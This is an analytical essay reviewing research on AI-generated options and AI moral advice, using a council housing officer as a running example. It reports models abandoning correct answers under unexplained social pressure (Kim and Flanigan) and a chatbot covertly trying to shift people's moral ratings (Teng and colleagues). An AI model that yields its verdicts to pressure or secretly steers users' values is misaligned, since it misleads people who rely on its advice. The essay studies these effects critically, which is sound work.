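Villiger argues that AI cannot use a person's messages and posts to predict, on the basis of her own values, whether she should have a child. Watching many videos of babies predicts nothing about her life as a parent unless the system also knows how parenthood turned out for other people who watched them, and the prediction then reflects those people's values rather than hers. Patterns in her past choices do reflect her values, but none of those choices was about having a child. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether she should give more weight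 to what she wants now or to what she would want after becoming a parent.

Villiger is probably right that no forecast can settle the matter, but a forecast can still be useful. If nine in ten people similar to a patient regretted an operation, the patient would be foolish to ignore that just because the regret was other people's. A wise friend with children has a similar limitation to the AI, because the friend can describe only their own life as a parent. But the friend has lived that life, and Villiger sees no reason to think that a simulated future self would help someone imagine the change more than the friend would.

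### The illusion of opting

Ji focuses on what happens before people compare options. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the life one is giving up. She contrasted it with converting, in which someone is pushed into new values without a real choice, and drifting, in which small steps add up to a commitment the person did not notice making. Ji argues that AI can lead people to convert or drift while they believe they are opting, however many options they have.

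For example, suppose a mother on the council's waiting list could have a larger flat in a town 100 miles away. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it produces 15 plans, each with a budget, a school and a list of employers. She compares them carefully and picks the ninth. She hasn't spent a week in the town, talked to anyone who made the same move, or found out how she would cope without her sister nearby. Having 15 plans makes the decision feel thorough, but on Ji's account she has selected an option without opting, because the plans were all written as if she already understood the move.

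Ji calls the ability she needed "meta-capacity", which means being able to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. People develop it slowly, with help from institutions, role models and chances to experiment. The danger is that AI shortens this process, so that a plan looks coherent and self-chosen before the person has tested it. People with little money and few trusted advisers face the greatest risk, because the chatbot may be their main source of guidance and a mistake would harm them most.

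Ji admits that families, teachers and markets also shape what people want, so influence alone cannot be the problem. An enthusiastic friend could talk the mother into moving just as quickly. The theory also lacks a clear test, since a person who has really opted and one who only thinks so may describe their choices the same way. Ji's main example, the security guard with the invented publishing contract, involves plain falsehoods and does not show how common the subtler problem is. A shorter list of plans would not have helped the mother either, because she mainly needed experience of the town.

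Ji proposes three duties for those who build and deploy these systems. "Existential honesty" would require the chatbot to tell the mother that it cannot predict what living there would mean to her. "Ecological rationality" would require its advice to fit her circumstances, including her lack of savings to pay for a move back. "Counterfactual reparation" would require preserving and repairing the alternatives that a recommendation closes off. The council could do this by keeping her place on its waiting list for a year after she moves.

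## Experiments on options generated by AI

Without a chatbot, the mother deciding whether to move 100 miles away would probably have thought of three or four plans instead of 15. Psychologists' research on how people come up with such short lists helps to show what a generative system changes.

### How people come up with options

Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, gave 477 people short descriptions of problems with no fixed set of answers. In one, a partner needs an expensive medicine that insurance doesn't cover. Participants listed six or eight things they could do, and in two of the three studies they then rated their own ideas. On average, they rated their first ideas highest. First ideas were also the most alike across participants, based on a language model used to measure how close sentences are in meaning.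 But each person's later ideas were more alike across different problems than their earlier ones. One participant suggested "do nothing" both for a friend whose arm was trapped in a crevice and for an unrelated problem involving a manager. These are averages, so a person's fifth idea may still be their best.

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues offer an explanation based on nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to choose a dinner without seeds, moisture or much chewing. They then listed every food that had come to mind. They rated 66% of these foods above average for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% above average for how well they suited that evening. People seem to think mostly of options that have worked before, and only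 then judge each one against the situation.

This method saves a lot of time. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions. It took one unit of time to evaluate an action and 25 to carry one out. In 1,025 units, the agent could evaluate every action and carry out the best one, or follow habit and carry out 41 worse ones. Whenever habit was a useful but imperfect guide, the agent did best by evaluating a shortlist of two to 12 actions. However, in unusual circumstances the best option may never come to mind. The scheme that lets families swap offers may be one such option, because nobody at the council had any experience of swaps.

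People also tend not to think of immoral options. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that people are biased towards treating immoral or irrational actions as impossible. According to Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants read about problems such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport, and judged whether each of 144 actions was possible. Those who had to answer within 1.5 seconds judged immoral or irrational actions, such as hijacking another car, to be impossible almost 40% of the time, while those with unlimited time rarely did.

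The participants judged actions that the researchers had listed, so the experiment doesn't directly show which actions the participants would have thought of themselves. But it fits *How we know what not to think*, a review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), which concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

The same habit can exclude harmless but odd ideas. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, people judged 240 actions in 12 scenarios, including one in which Emily finds nuts in a cake meant for a class with an allergic child. When rushed, they were more likely to say that improbable or irrational actions were impermissible. An officer with an hour to read 20 schemes might reject the swap scheme partly because it is strange.

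### How language models search

Language models and people go through possible actions in different orders. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* compared lists of options from people and two older models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 often went back to groups of similar ideas that it had already left, while people moved on more steadily. GPT-4 went back less often than people did, but also left each group sooner. Paris-Colombo (2026) concludes in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* that current models still fail to reproduce the human balance between exploring related ideas and jumping to new ones.

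Models also differ from people in the goals they choose. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans’ in an Open-Ended Task*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. All four diverged substantially from people. This matters when someone gives an agent a vague instruction and assumes it will choose the goals a person would.

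None of these comparisons measures whether models leave out immoral options as people do. Developers train models on answers that people prefer, which should discourage suggestions like hijacking a car. But this training may work better against proposals that sound wrong than against those whose harm appears only in the results. Scheme 1, for example, sounds reasonable because it houses the people who have waited longest.

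When a colleague suggests three schemes, the officer can usually assume that the colleague never thought of anything outrageous or dismissed it at once. She has less reason to assume this about a system's 20 schemes, so she has to rule out outrageous ones deliberately, which a colleague would have done without noticing. A colleague might still have suggested Scheme 1, because resetting the wait of a family that refuses an offer doesn't look immoral. But with only three schemes to read, the officer could have spent 20 minutes on it.

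### Better stories that resemble one another

However, generated options can bring real gains. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence story ideas; some could request only one and the rest up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

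Writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which here meant roughly whether the story suited its readers and could become a published book. Access to one idea raised scores by 5.4% and 3.7%. Most of the improvement came from people who had done worse on an earlier creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from each other as possible. The most creative writers gained little. Writers' ratings of their own stories didn't differ between the groups, so those who benefited apparently couldn't tell that they had.

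The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was in meaning to the average of the others in its group. Access to one idea moved stories closer to that average by about a tenth of the full range among unassisted stories. The shift was modest, and writers couldn't write their own requests or reply to the model. Different requests might have produced more variety. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the system while readers as a group get less variety.

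Similar options could matter more in housing than in fiction. If every English council asked the same model for schemes, each might get a better one than it would have written itself. But there would be fewer different schemes to compare, and a flaw like the one in Scheme 1 could appear across the country at once.

### Attack plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested AI-generated options under time pressure in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software drafts courses of action, such as which aircraft should strike which targets with which weapons. After the second trial, a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that staff had written three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. He added that not all of the AI plans would work.

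Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two suppliers in that trial each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that one adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and a commander could not read all 300 to find them.

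The third trial paired American, Canadian and British operators with seven development teams. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a US military news release from DVIDS, gives results reported by Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme. He said that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid", while people typically took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans met that standard. He also said that his team had seen no hallucinations, which are false details that software presents as fact. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

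These figures come from the organisation that ran the trial, and they compare the best of several systems with typical human performance. The significance of the 97% figure depends on who judged the plans, what test they applied, and whether they knew which plans came from software. A viable plan may still be unacceptable. Ohlund listed the factors as risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. Unless "risk" includes risk to civilians near the target, a plan could do well on all five and be unlawful.

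Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, called the tools "not perfect" in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*. She thinks they let people consider more options faster, and predicts that people and machines together will outperform either alone.

### Creating and deciding

Earlier experiments on other tasks give reason to doubt that this prediction holds generally. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each combination of a person and an AI system with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse overall and in tasks that involved making decisions, but better in tasks that involved creating content.

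A hypothetical example shows how a person working with an AI system can make worse decisions than the system alone. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 cases right and the person alone gets 80. If the person overrules ten of the system's correct answers and corrects four of its wrong ones, together they get 84 right. To do better than the system alone, the person has to know when it is wrong. A writer has an easier job because she can keep one good phrase from a bad draft and discard the rest.

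The result for creative tasks is less certain, because only about a tenth of the pooled results came from them. Most of the experiments also used software older than today's generative systems. Still, the contrast suggests that the officer would gain more from the schemes a system generates than from its recommendation of one. It doesn't show how good her choice would be, because the experiments needed some way to score performance, and people who disagree about fairness would score her allocation differently.

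### Proposals that a computer can check

Scoring is straightforward in some parts of mathematics, because a computer program can confirm that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI published a set of mathematics manuscripts produced by AI, some of them with machine-checked proofs. A reader can accept the logic of a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but a mathematician has to read the manuscripts without one and may miss a mistake.

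Even a poor generator is useful if its output can be checked easily and reliably. If only one in 100 of its proofs is correct, a mathematician can generate 1,000, keep the ten or so that pass, and ignore the rest. Without a checker, she would have to read 1,000 proofs, most of them wrong.

No program can check in this way whether a housing scheme is fair. The council can automate some narrower checks, such as whether a scheme gives a family a flat up stairs they can't climb, or houses a much smaller share of disabled applicants than of others. These checks are worth running on all 20 schemes, and either would probably have exposed Scheme 1 if the council had thought of it. But somebody has to think of each check, and a scheme that passes them all may still be unfair.

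A machine-checked proof also requires a person to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes that statement.

### When the system misreads the menu

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, build a formal model of a similar problem in recommendations. In their example, someone asks an AI system for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. It interprets "economics" broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal. The model has three parts:

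- S is the menu, meaning the options the person is actually choosing from.
- I(S) is the menu as the system interprets it, which may leave out some options and include others that aren't in S.
- c(S) is the recommendation, which is whichever option in I(S) the system ranks highest.

The person can see S and c(S), but not I(S) or the system's ranking. Kops and Tsakas start with only one assumption, which they call monotonicity. If a larger menu T contains every option in S, then I(T) contains every option in I(S).

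This assumption lets the person work out part of the system's ranking. Suppose the system recommends Flat B from a small menu, and Flat A when more flats are added. The system's interpretation of the small menu included Flat B, so its interpretation of the larger menu must include Flat B too. Since the system picked Flat A from the larger menu, it ranks A above B. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits the model exactly when such comparisons never form a cycle.

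But a person can agree with every recommendation and still not share the system's preferences. Suppose the officer dislikes the swap scheme, and the system always leaves that scheme out of its interpretation. They can agree whenever she asks the system to choose between two or more schemes, even if the system would rank the swap scheme first once it considered it.

To verify that the system shares her preferences, she needs a stronger condition, which Kops and Tsakas call double monotonicity: I(S) is contained in I(T) if and only if S is contained in T. They prove that this permits only one kind of misinterpretation, in which the system consistently swaps the options' labels without treating two options as the same. She can then work out both the labels and the system's ranking from its recommendations, and compare that ranking with her own.

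Suppose a system ranks Flat A above Flat B and Flat B above Flat C, but its records are mixed up, so it treats A as B, B as C, and C as A. If the officer offers it B and C, it compares C and A and recommends A. She would notice that, because A isn't on offer. But if she offers it A and B, it compares B and C and recommends B. That answer looks normal, although A is better by the system's own ranking. She can find the error by offering one flat at a time, because when she offers only A, the system recommends B.

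The system's recommendations always come from the menu if it also satisfies idempotence, which means that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. If the system interpreted flat A as flat B, idempotence would require it to interpret B as B. It would then interpret both flats as B, which double monotonicity forbids, so it has to interpret each flat as itself. Kops and Tsakas show that recommendations fit this version of the model if and only if they pass a standard economic test of rational choice, which requires that a system that ever picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available.

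Kops and Tsakas prove that if the only thing known about a system is that it always recommends something on the menu, nobody can infer anything about how it ranks the options. A system that recommends A from a menu of A and B may prefer A, or it may have ignored B.

These results apply equally to a human adviser who misunderstands the question. They are difficult to use in practice because the conditions concern every possible menu, and 20 schemes can form 1,048,575 menus. The officer could test all 20 single schemes and all 190 pairs and still leave more than a million menus untested. The model also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same menu, which a language model may not do. Kops and Tsakas suggest extending the theory to choices that vary.

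A bigger difficulty is that the officer has to know which options are available. She can easily see that Flat A is not, but if she asks for the best lawful scheme, she may not be able to tell whether the one she gets is lawful. She also needs her own ranking to compare with the system's, and it won't include schemes she has never considered.

### One bad scheme in 20

Suppose that 5% of a system's proposals are unacceptable, independently of one another. All 20 proposals on a list would then be acceptable about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the list would contain at least one unacceptable proposal about 64% of the time. Even if 97% of proposals were sound, as reported for the best DASH system, a list of 20 would contain at least one bad proposal about 46% of the time.

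A bad scheme on the list harms nobody if the officer rejects it. If she picked at random, she would choose an unacceptable scheme only 5% of the time, however long the list. The risk is higher if she picks the scheme that scores highest on a single measure, because breaking a rule can improve the score. A system that is free to ignore disabled applicants can produce every scheme that protects them and many that don't, so its best possible score is at least as high as it would be if it had to protect them.

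Scheme 1 has this kind of advantage on waiting times. Suppose one of the disabled applicants has waited six years and refused a flat with stairs last month. Scheme 1 counts her wait from the refusal, so her recorded wait is one month. Leaving her without a flat therefore barely affects the average recorded wait, and the rule that harms her improves the scheme's result.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Each acceptable scheme gets a random score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each unacceptable scheme gets a score in the same way, plus 20 points for breaking a rule.

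| Schemes on the list | Chance that at least one is unacceptable | Chance that an unacceptable one ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 65% |

The 20-point advantage is invented. Without it, an unacceptable scheme would rank first 5% of the time, however long the list was. If schemes that broke the rule always scored higher than schemes that followed it, the last column would match the middle one, and an unacceptable scheme would rank first in 64% of lists of 20.

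The schemes are also unlikely to be independent, because generated ideas tend to be alike. If the 20 schemes were five versions each of four ideas, and each idea had a 5% chance of being unacceptable, the chance of getting at least one unacceptable scheme would fall to about 19%. But unacceptable schemes would then come in groups of five, and the officer might take their similarity as a sign that the idea was sound.

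Removing bad schemes before ranking the rest helps considerably. If automatic checks caught four out of five unacceptable proposals, the chance that at least one remained on a list of 20 would fall from 64% to 18%. Any that remained would have faults nobody had thought to check for, and might still score well because of those faults. If one scheme beats the others by a wide margin, the officer should find out which rule accounts for its lead before she signs it.

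## Experiments on moral advice from AI

Suppose the officer asks the system which scheme is fairest, it recommends one with four sentences of reasons, and she agrees. She may have weighed the reasons, or she may have accepted the recommendation and only skimmed them. One way to find out is to give other people the same recommendation without the reasons. If they agree just as often, the reasons probably made little difference. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on members of the public.

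### The uncle's laptop

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, report three experiments on everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants used a slider to say what should happen, from −50 (the selfish choice) to 50 (the altruistic one). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written the advice in advance.

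In the first study, 189 people in the UK read about six such conflicts, each with four sentences of advice. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Because participants answered only once, after reading the advice, the study can't show whether the selfish advice made anyone more selfish or whether the whole difference came from the altruistic advice making people less selfish.

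The second study measured people's answers before and after the advice. Its 490 participants believed they were testing a new system called AdviceAI. It gave half of them useful answers to their questions and the rest useless ones. For example, it told one person who asked how to handle lazy teammates that the group should hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. AdviceAI then gave everyone one of the sensible passages from the first study, about the laptop or a used car.

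AdviceAI's bad track record did not weaken the effect of its advice. According to the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish choice, whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved answers towards the altruistic choice by about 6 points when AdviceAI had been useful and 11 when it had been useless, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

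People might have ignored AdviceAI's record because they were judging its reasons, and a poor source can still give a good argument. Or they might have checked only that this piece of advice looked sensible, and then adopted its verdict. The third study tried to separate these explanations. All 663 participants interacted with the useful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish choice. One group saw the recommendation with the usual reasons. A second saw it followed by a neutral restatement of the situation, to keep the length similar. A third saw it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

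The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase this shift. With absurd reasons, answers moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong.

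I would put the conclusion less firmly, because the study could have missed a real effect of good reasons.

 

The published averages imply that the recommendation shifted answers by about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. Individual answers varied so much that the true benefit of good reasons could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 7 points, and a 7-point benefit would double the effect of the recommendation.

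The neutral restatement also causes a problem because it mentioned both prices. Someone who reads "sell it for more money" can work out that the reason is the extra $100. If that changes their mind, the recommendation has prompted them to think of a reason, which is closer to what Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call inspiration than to deference. The officer, by contrast, could easily miss the rule about waiting times that provides the main reason against Scheme 1. If the system recommends Scheme 1 without mentioning that rule, she can't work out the reason from a summary.

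### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found a similar pattern with a much more extreme dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. In May 2023, 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether pushing the stranger was right. ChatGPT had written both pieces of advice in December 2022. Some participants saw the advice with its supporting argument, and others only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

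| Stated source | Argument included | Judged pushing right after advice in favour | Judged pushing right after advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were not significantly more likely to follow it, whichever source it came from.

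These figures probably overstate the influence of advice in ordinary life. Krügel and colleagues counted only people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. This made the comparison between sources cleaner, but it excluded people who had paid little attention, whom the advice had presumably influenced least. Nobody judged the case without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far each recommendation moved people. In earlier research, most people thought pushing the stranger was wrong, which suggests that the advice to push him had the larger effect.

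Krügel and colleagues think people follow such advice because it offers an easy way out of a distressing choice. Among those who followed it, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than people who thought it came from a moral adviser, although the advice was worded identically. The researchers suspect the first group knew ChatGPT had little moral authority and so justified their choice afterwards by telling themselves the advice made sense. This is possible, but they didn't measure distress or relief. In the published version, *Justification optional*, they say only that advice might offer an escape.

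If they are right, the tendency to accept a verdict without an explanation isn't specific to AI, because people did the same with a human adviser. An officer would then need protection from a confident colleague's unexplained opinion as well as from the system's.

### Following advice from a distrusted source

Participants in the laptop study trusted the philosopher more than ChatGPT, but the philosopher influenced them no more than ChatGPT did. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a similar gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (appealing to rules and duties) rather than utilitarian (appealing to the greatest overall wellbeing).

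The University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions is still some way off* reports that participants expected to disagree with an artificial adviser in the future even when they agreed with its current decision.

A council therefore shouldn't take an officer's distrust of the system as evidence that she decides independently. It would learn more by having her choose a scheme before and after she sees the system's recommendation, and counting how often she switches. Frequent switching wouldn't prove that she was deferring, since the recommendation might have included something she had missed, but her manager would have reason to ask what changed her mind.

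### Changes that last two weeks

A lasting change in how someone judges similar cases matters more than a single changed judgement. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again, with about 49 exchanges per person in total. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

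The researchers used a method called process dissociation to measure the two kinds of moral inclination separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better overall result, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it, so both theories count against the act. Let I be the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first ten, and C the share they reject in the other ten. The method's standard formulas are:

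- Utilitarian score: U = C − I
- Deontological score: D = I ÷ (1 − U)

The utilitarian score is high if someone rejects harm mainly when it isn't worth it. The deontological score estimates how often they reject harm when the consequences don't settle their answer. For example, a person who rejects eight of ten harmful acts that aren't worth it and four of ten that are has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of about 0.67. If they later reject nine and two, their utilitarian score rises to 0.7 while their deontological score stays the same. Counting the harmful acts they reject would miss this, because the total would fall only from 12 to 11.

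Each version of GPT-4o raised the score that matched its own theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. By this measure, about two fifths of the deontological difference and a quarter of the utilitarian one had disappeared, although Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

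This experiment had no group without AI, but both groups repeated the same dilemmas, so repetition alone can't explain why they diverged. Repetition may partly explain why the difference lasted, because some participants could have remembered their answers from the discussion and given them again. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have better tested whether people had changed how they think.

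Their second experiment had 274 American participants, including a group that judged the dilemmas without AI, but no follow-up. The deontological version again raised deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to support new policies, from abortion rights to mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues infer that the discussions affected people's political views even though they didn't mention politics. However, they randomly assigned only the chatbots, so something else could explain the link between scores and policy views. Religious participants, for instance, might both score higher and oppose abortion whatever the chatbot said. Directly comparing each group's average support for the policies would provide stronger evidence. The utilitarian version raised utilitarian scores but had no such indirect effect on policy views.

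Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, ran a smaller experiment with 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked for five minutes to a chatbot running on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro model. The chatbot secretly tried to change their rating in four of the conversations and chatted about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs, in the other four.

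The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and were 6.8 at the follow-up. For 26 of these people, it had also tried to raise low ratings, which rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither of these later changes was statistically significant.

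The design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, this tendency would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. But ratings in the neutral conversations initially averaged about 5.5, so their stability doesn't show that extreme ratings would also have stayed the same. Randomly choosing the direction of the argument for each participant would have dealt with the problem.

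They also infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it. The experiment also had no human persuader, so it can't support the suggestion that AI's influence lasts longer than other people's.

Small samples can show that an effect exists, but they estimate its size poorly and reveal little about who is most susceptible. More participants wouldn't fix the other weakness of these experiments, which is that the dilemmas were staged. Nobody lost a laptop, disappointed an uncle or had to defend an answer to the person it harmed. The officer knows that 15 families will be left without a flat and that one of them may take the council to court. That might make her read more carefully, or make her more grateful for a verdict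 she can repeat. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers with military cadets, comes closer to real work, but it used fixed advice and one type of trade-off. The paper suggests giving people repeated advice on different dilemmas to see whether they eventually adopt the adviser's moral outlook.

### How people rate the advice

Following advice is less risky if the advice is good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested the quality of GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. GPT-4 wrote its own answers, using one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The researchers recruited 100 members of the public, 69 MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy to assess the answers without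 knowing who had written each one.

Participants who rated answers one at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who compared two answers to the same dilemma preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The public preferred GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time, the experts 56% and the MBA students 51%, but only the public's preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these comparisons, so their figure is very uncertain.

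People's ability to tell where advice comes from seems to depend partly on how the advice is written. Meincke and colleagues cite one earlier study in which readers couldn't distinguish ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of professional sources, including The Ethicist. In another, readers could distinguish GPT-4's moral reasoning from that of philosophy undergraduates, perhaps because nobody had instructed the model to write like a human expert.

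In their main experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI system, without showing them any advice. They preferred the human in 72.6% of cases. A second group saw both answers with their sources and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time. A third group saw the same answers without the sources and chose his 46.3% of the time.

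The researchers conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they have seen how good it is. But the first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone might find GPT-4's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. Comparing the second and third groups is fairer because they answered the same question. Between those groups, naming the sources lowered the share of people who found GPT-4's answer more useful by about seven percentage points.

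Usefulness ratings also don't show whether an answer is right. A reader can find an answer clear and thoughtful without noticing that it omits the most important fact, so a case for Scheme 1 based on waiting times might score well. Newspaper dilemmas also come with the relevant facts already selected, unlike the officer's 40 files.

### Verdicts that change under pressure

Good advice should also stay the same unless the user gives a reason to change it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama models from Meta, one model from Mistral, and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Each model chose between two answers to factual and moral questions. The researchers then told it that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers, without saying why.

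Kim and Flanigan measured how often this pressure corrected a wrong answer and how often it overturned a right one. The ratio of the first rate to the second is above 1 if a model is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. On moral questions, the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, a ratio of about 1.2. Across all nine models, the average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure.

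That conclusion has a serious weakness. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the answer key on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about what they would have scored by guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of its answers. Pressure should overturn both at about the same rate, so any such model should have a ratio near 1. GPT-4o got 84.7% of the factual questions right but only 48.6% of the moral ones, which might mean that it had trouble with the format of the moral questions or that the key was poor.

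The experiment is better evidence of how often models change their answers under pressure. Under strong pressure, they changed about 37% of their moral answers on average, without receiving any new facts or arguments. GPT-4o-mini changed 68% of the moral answers that matched the key, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason before answering made these changes more frequent in both directions, and telling them to judge independently made them less frequent.

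A model's moral verdict can also depend on how a narrator tells the story and how researchers ask for a judgement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that varied both while keeping the moral conflict the same. The way researchers asked often affected whether the model blamed or excused the narrator.

The nine models Kim and Flanigan tested came out before 2026, as did the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models that wrote the advice in several of the experiments above. Newer models may change their verdicts less under pressure. But greater ability may not be enough, since the models that did best on factual questions were better at resisting misleading factual pressure but no better at resisting misleading moral pressure. Nine models are too few to show whether this pattern holds more generally.

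These results are a particular problem for an officer who tends to defer. If she mentions that her manager likes Scheme 1, the system may recommend it for that reason alone, and she may mistake the recommendation for independent support. She can check by asking in two separate conversations, saying in one that her manager likes Scheme 1 and in the other that he likes Scheme 2. If the system recommends the manager's choice both times, she should ignore its recommendation.

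### Separating deference from persuasion

A better experiment would use a case in which people can't guess the reason for the advice from the question. For example, housing staff could choose between two schemes that look equally good in summary. Scheme B reserves the flats with lifts for people who can't climb stairs, but only the full rules mention this. One group would get no advice, a second would get a bare recommendation of Scheme B, a third would learn about the lifts without a recommendation, and a fourth would get both. Comparing the second and third groups with the first would show whether the recommendation or the reason, on its own, led more people to choose Scheme B.

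The fourth group is the most like the officer, and its members could have been moved by either. The researchers could find out by changing one thing after people had chosen Scheme B:

| What participants learn afterwards | Someone who deferred | Someone persuaded by the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system picked its recommendation at random | Should reconsider | Should keep her choice |
| The lifts will be out of service all year | Has no reason to reconsider until the system changes its advice | Should reconsider |

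The first change is like Sonja learning that Rahij, who told her about the rain, is a liar. Participants would need to confirm the rule about lifts for themselves, or they would have good grounds to doubt it too. The second change applies the tracking test to a person, by removing the reason and seeing whether her choice changes. Many people would probably fall between the two columns, giving some weight to the reason and some to the recommendation.

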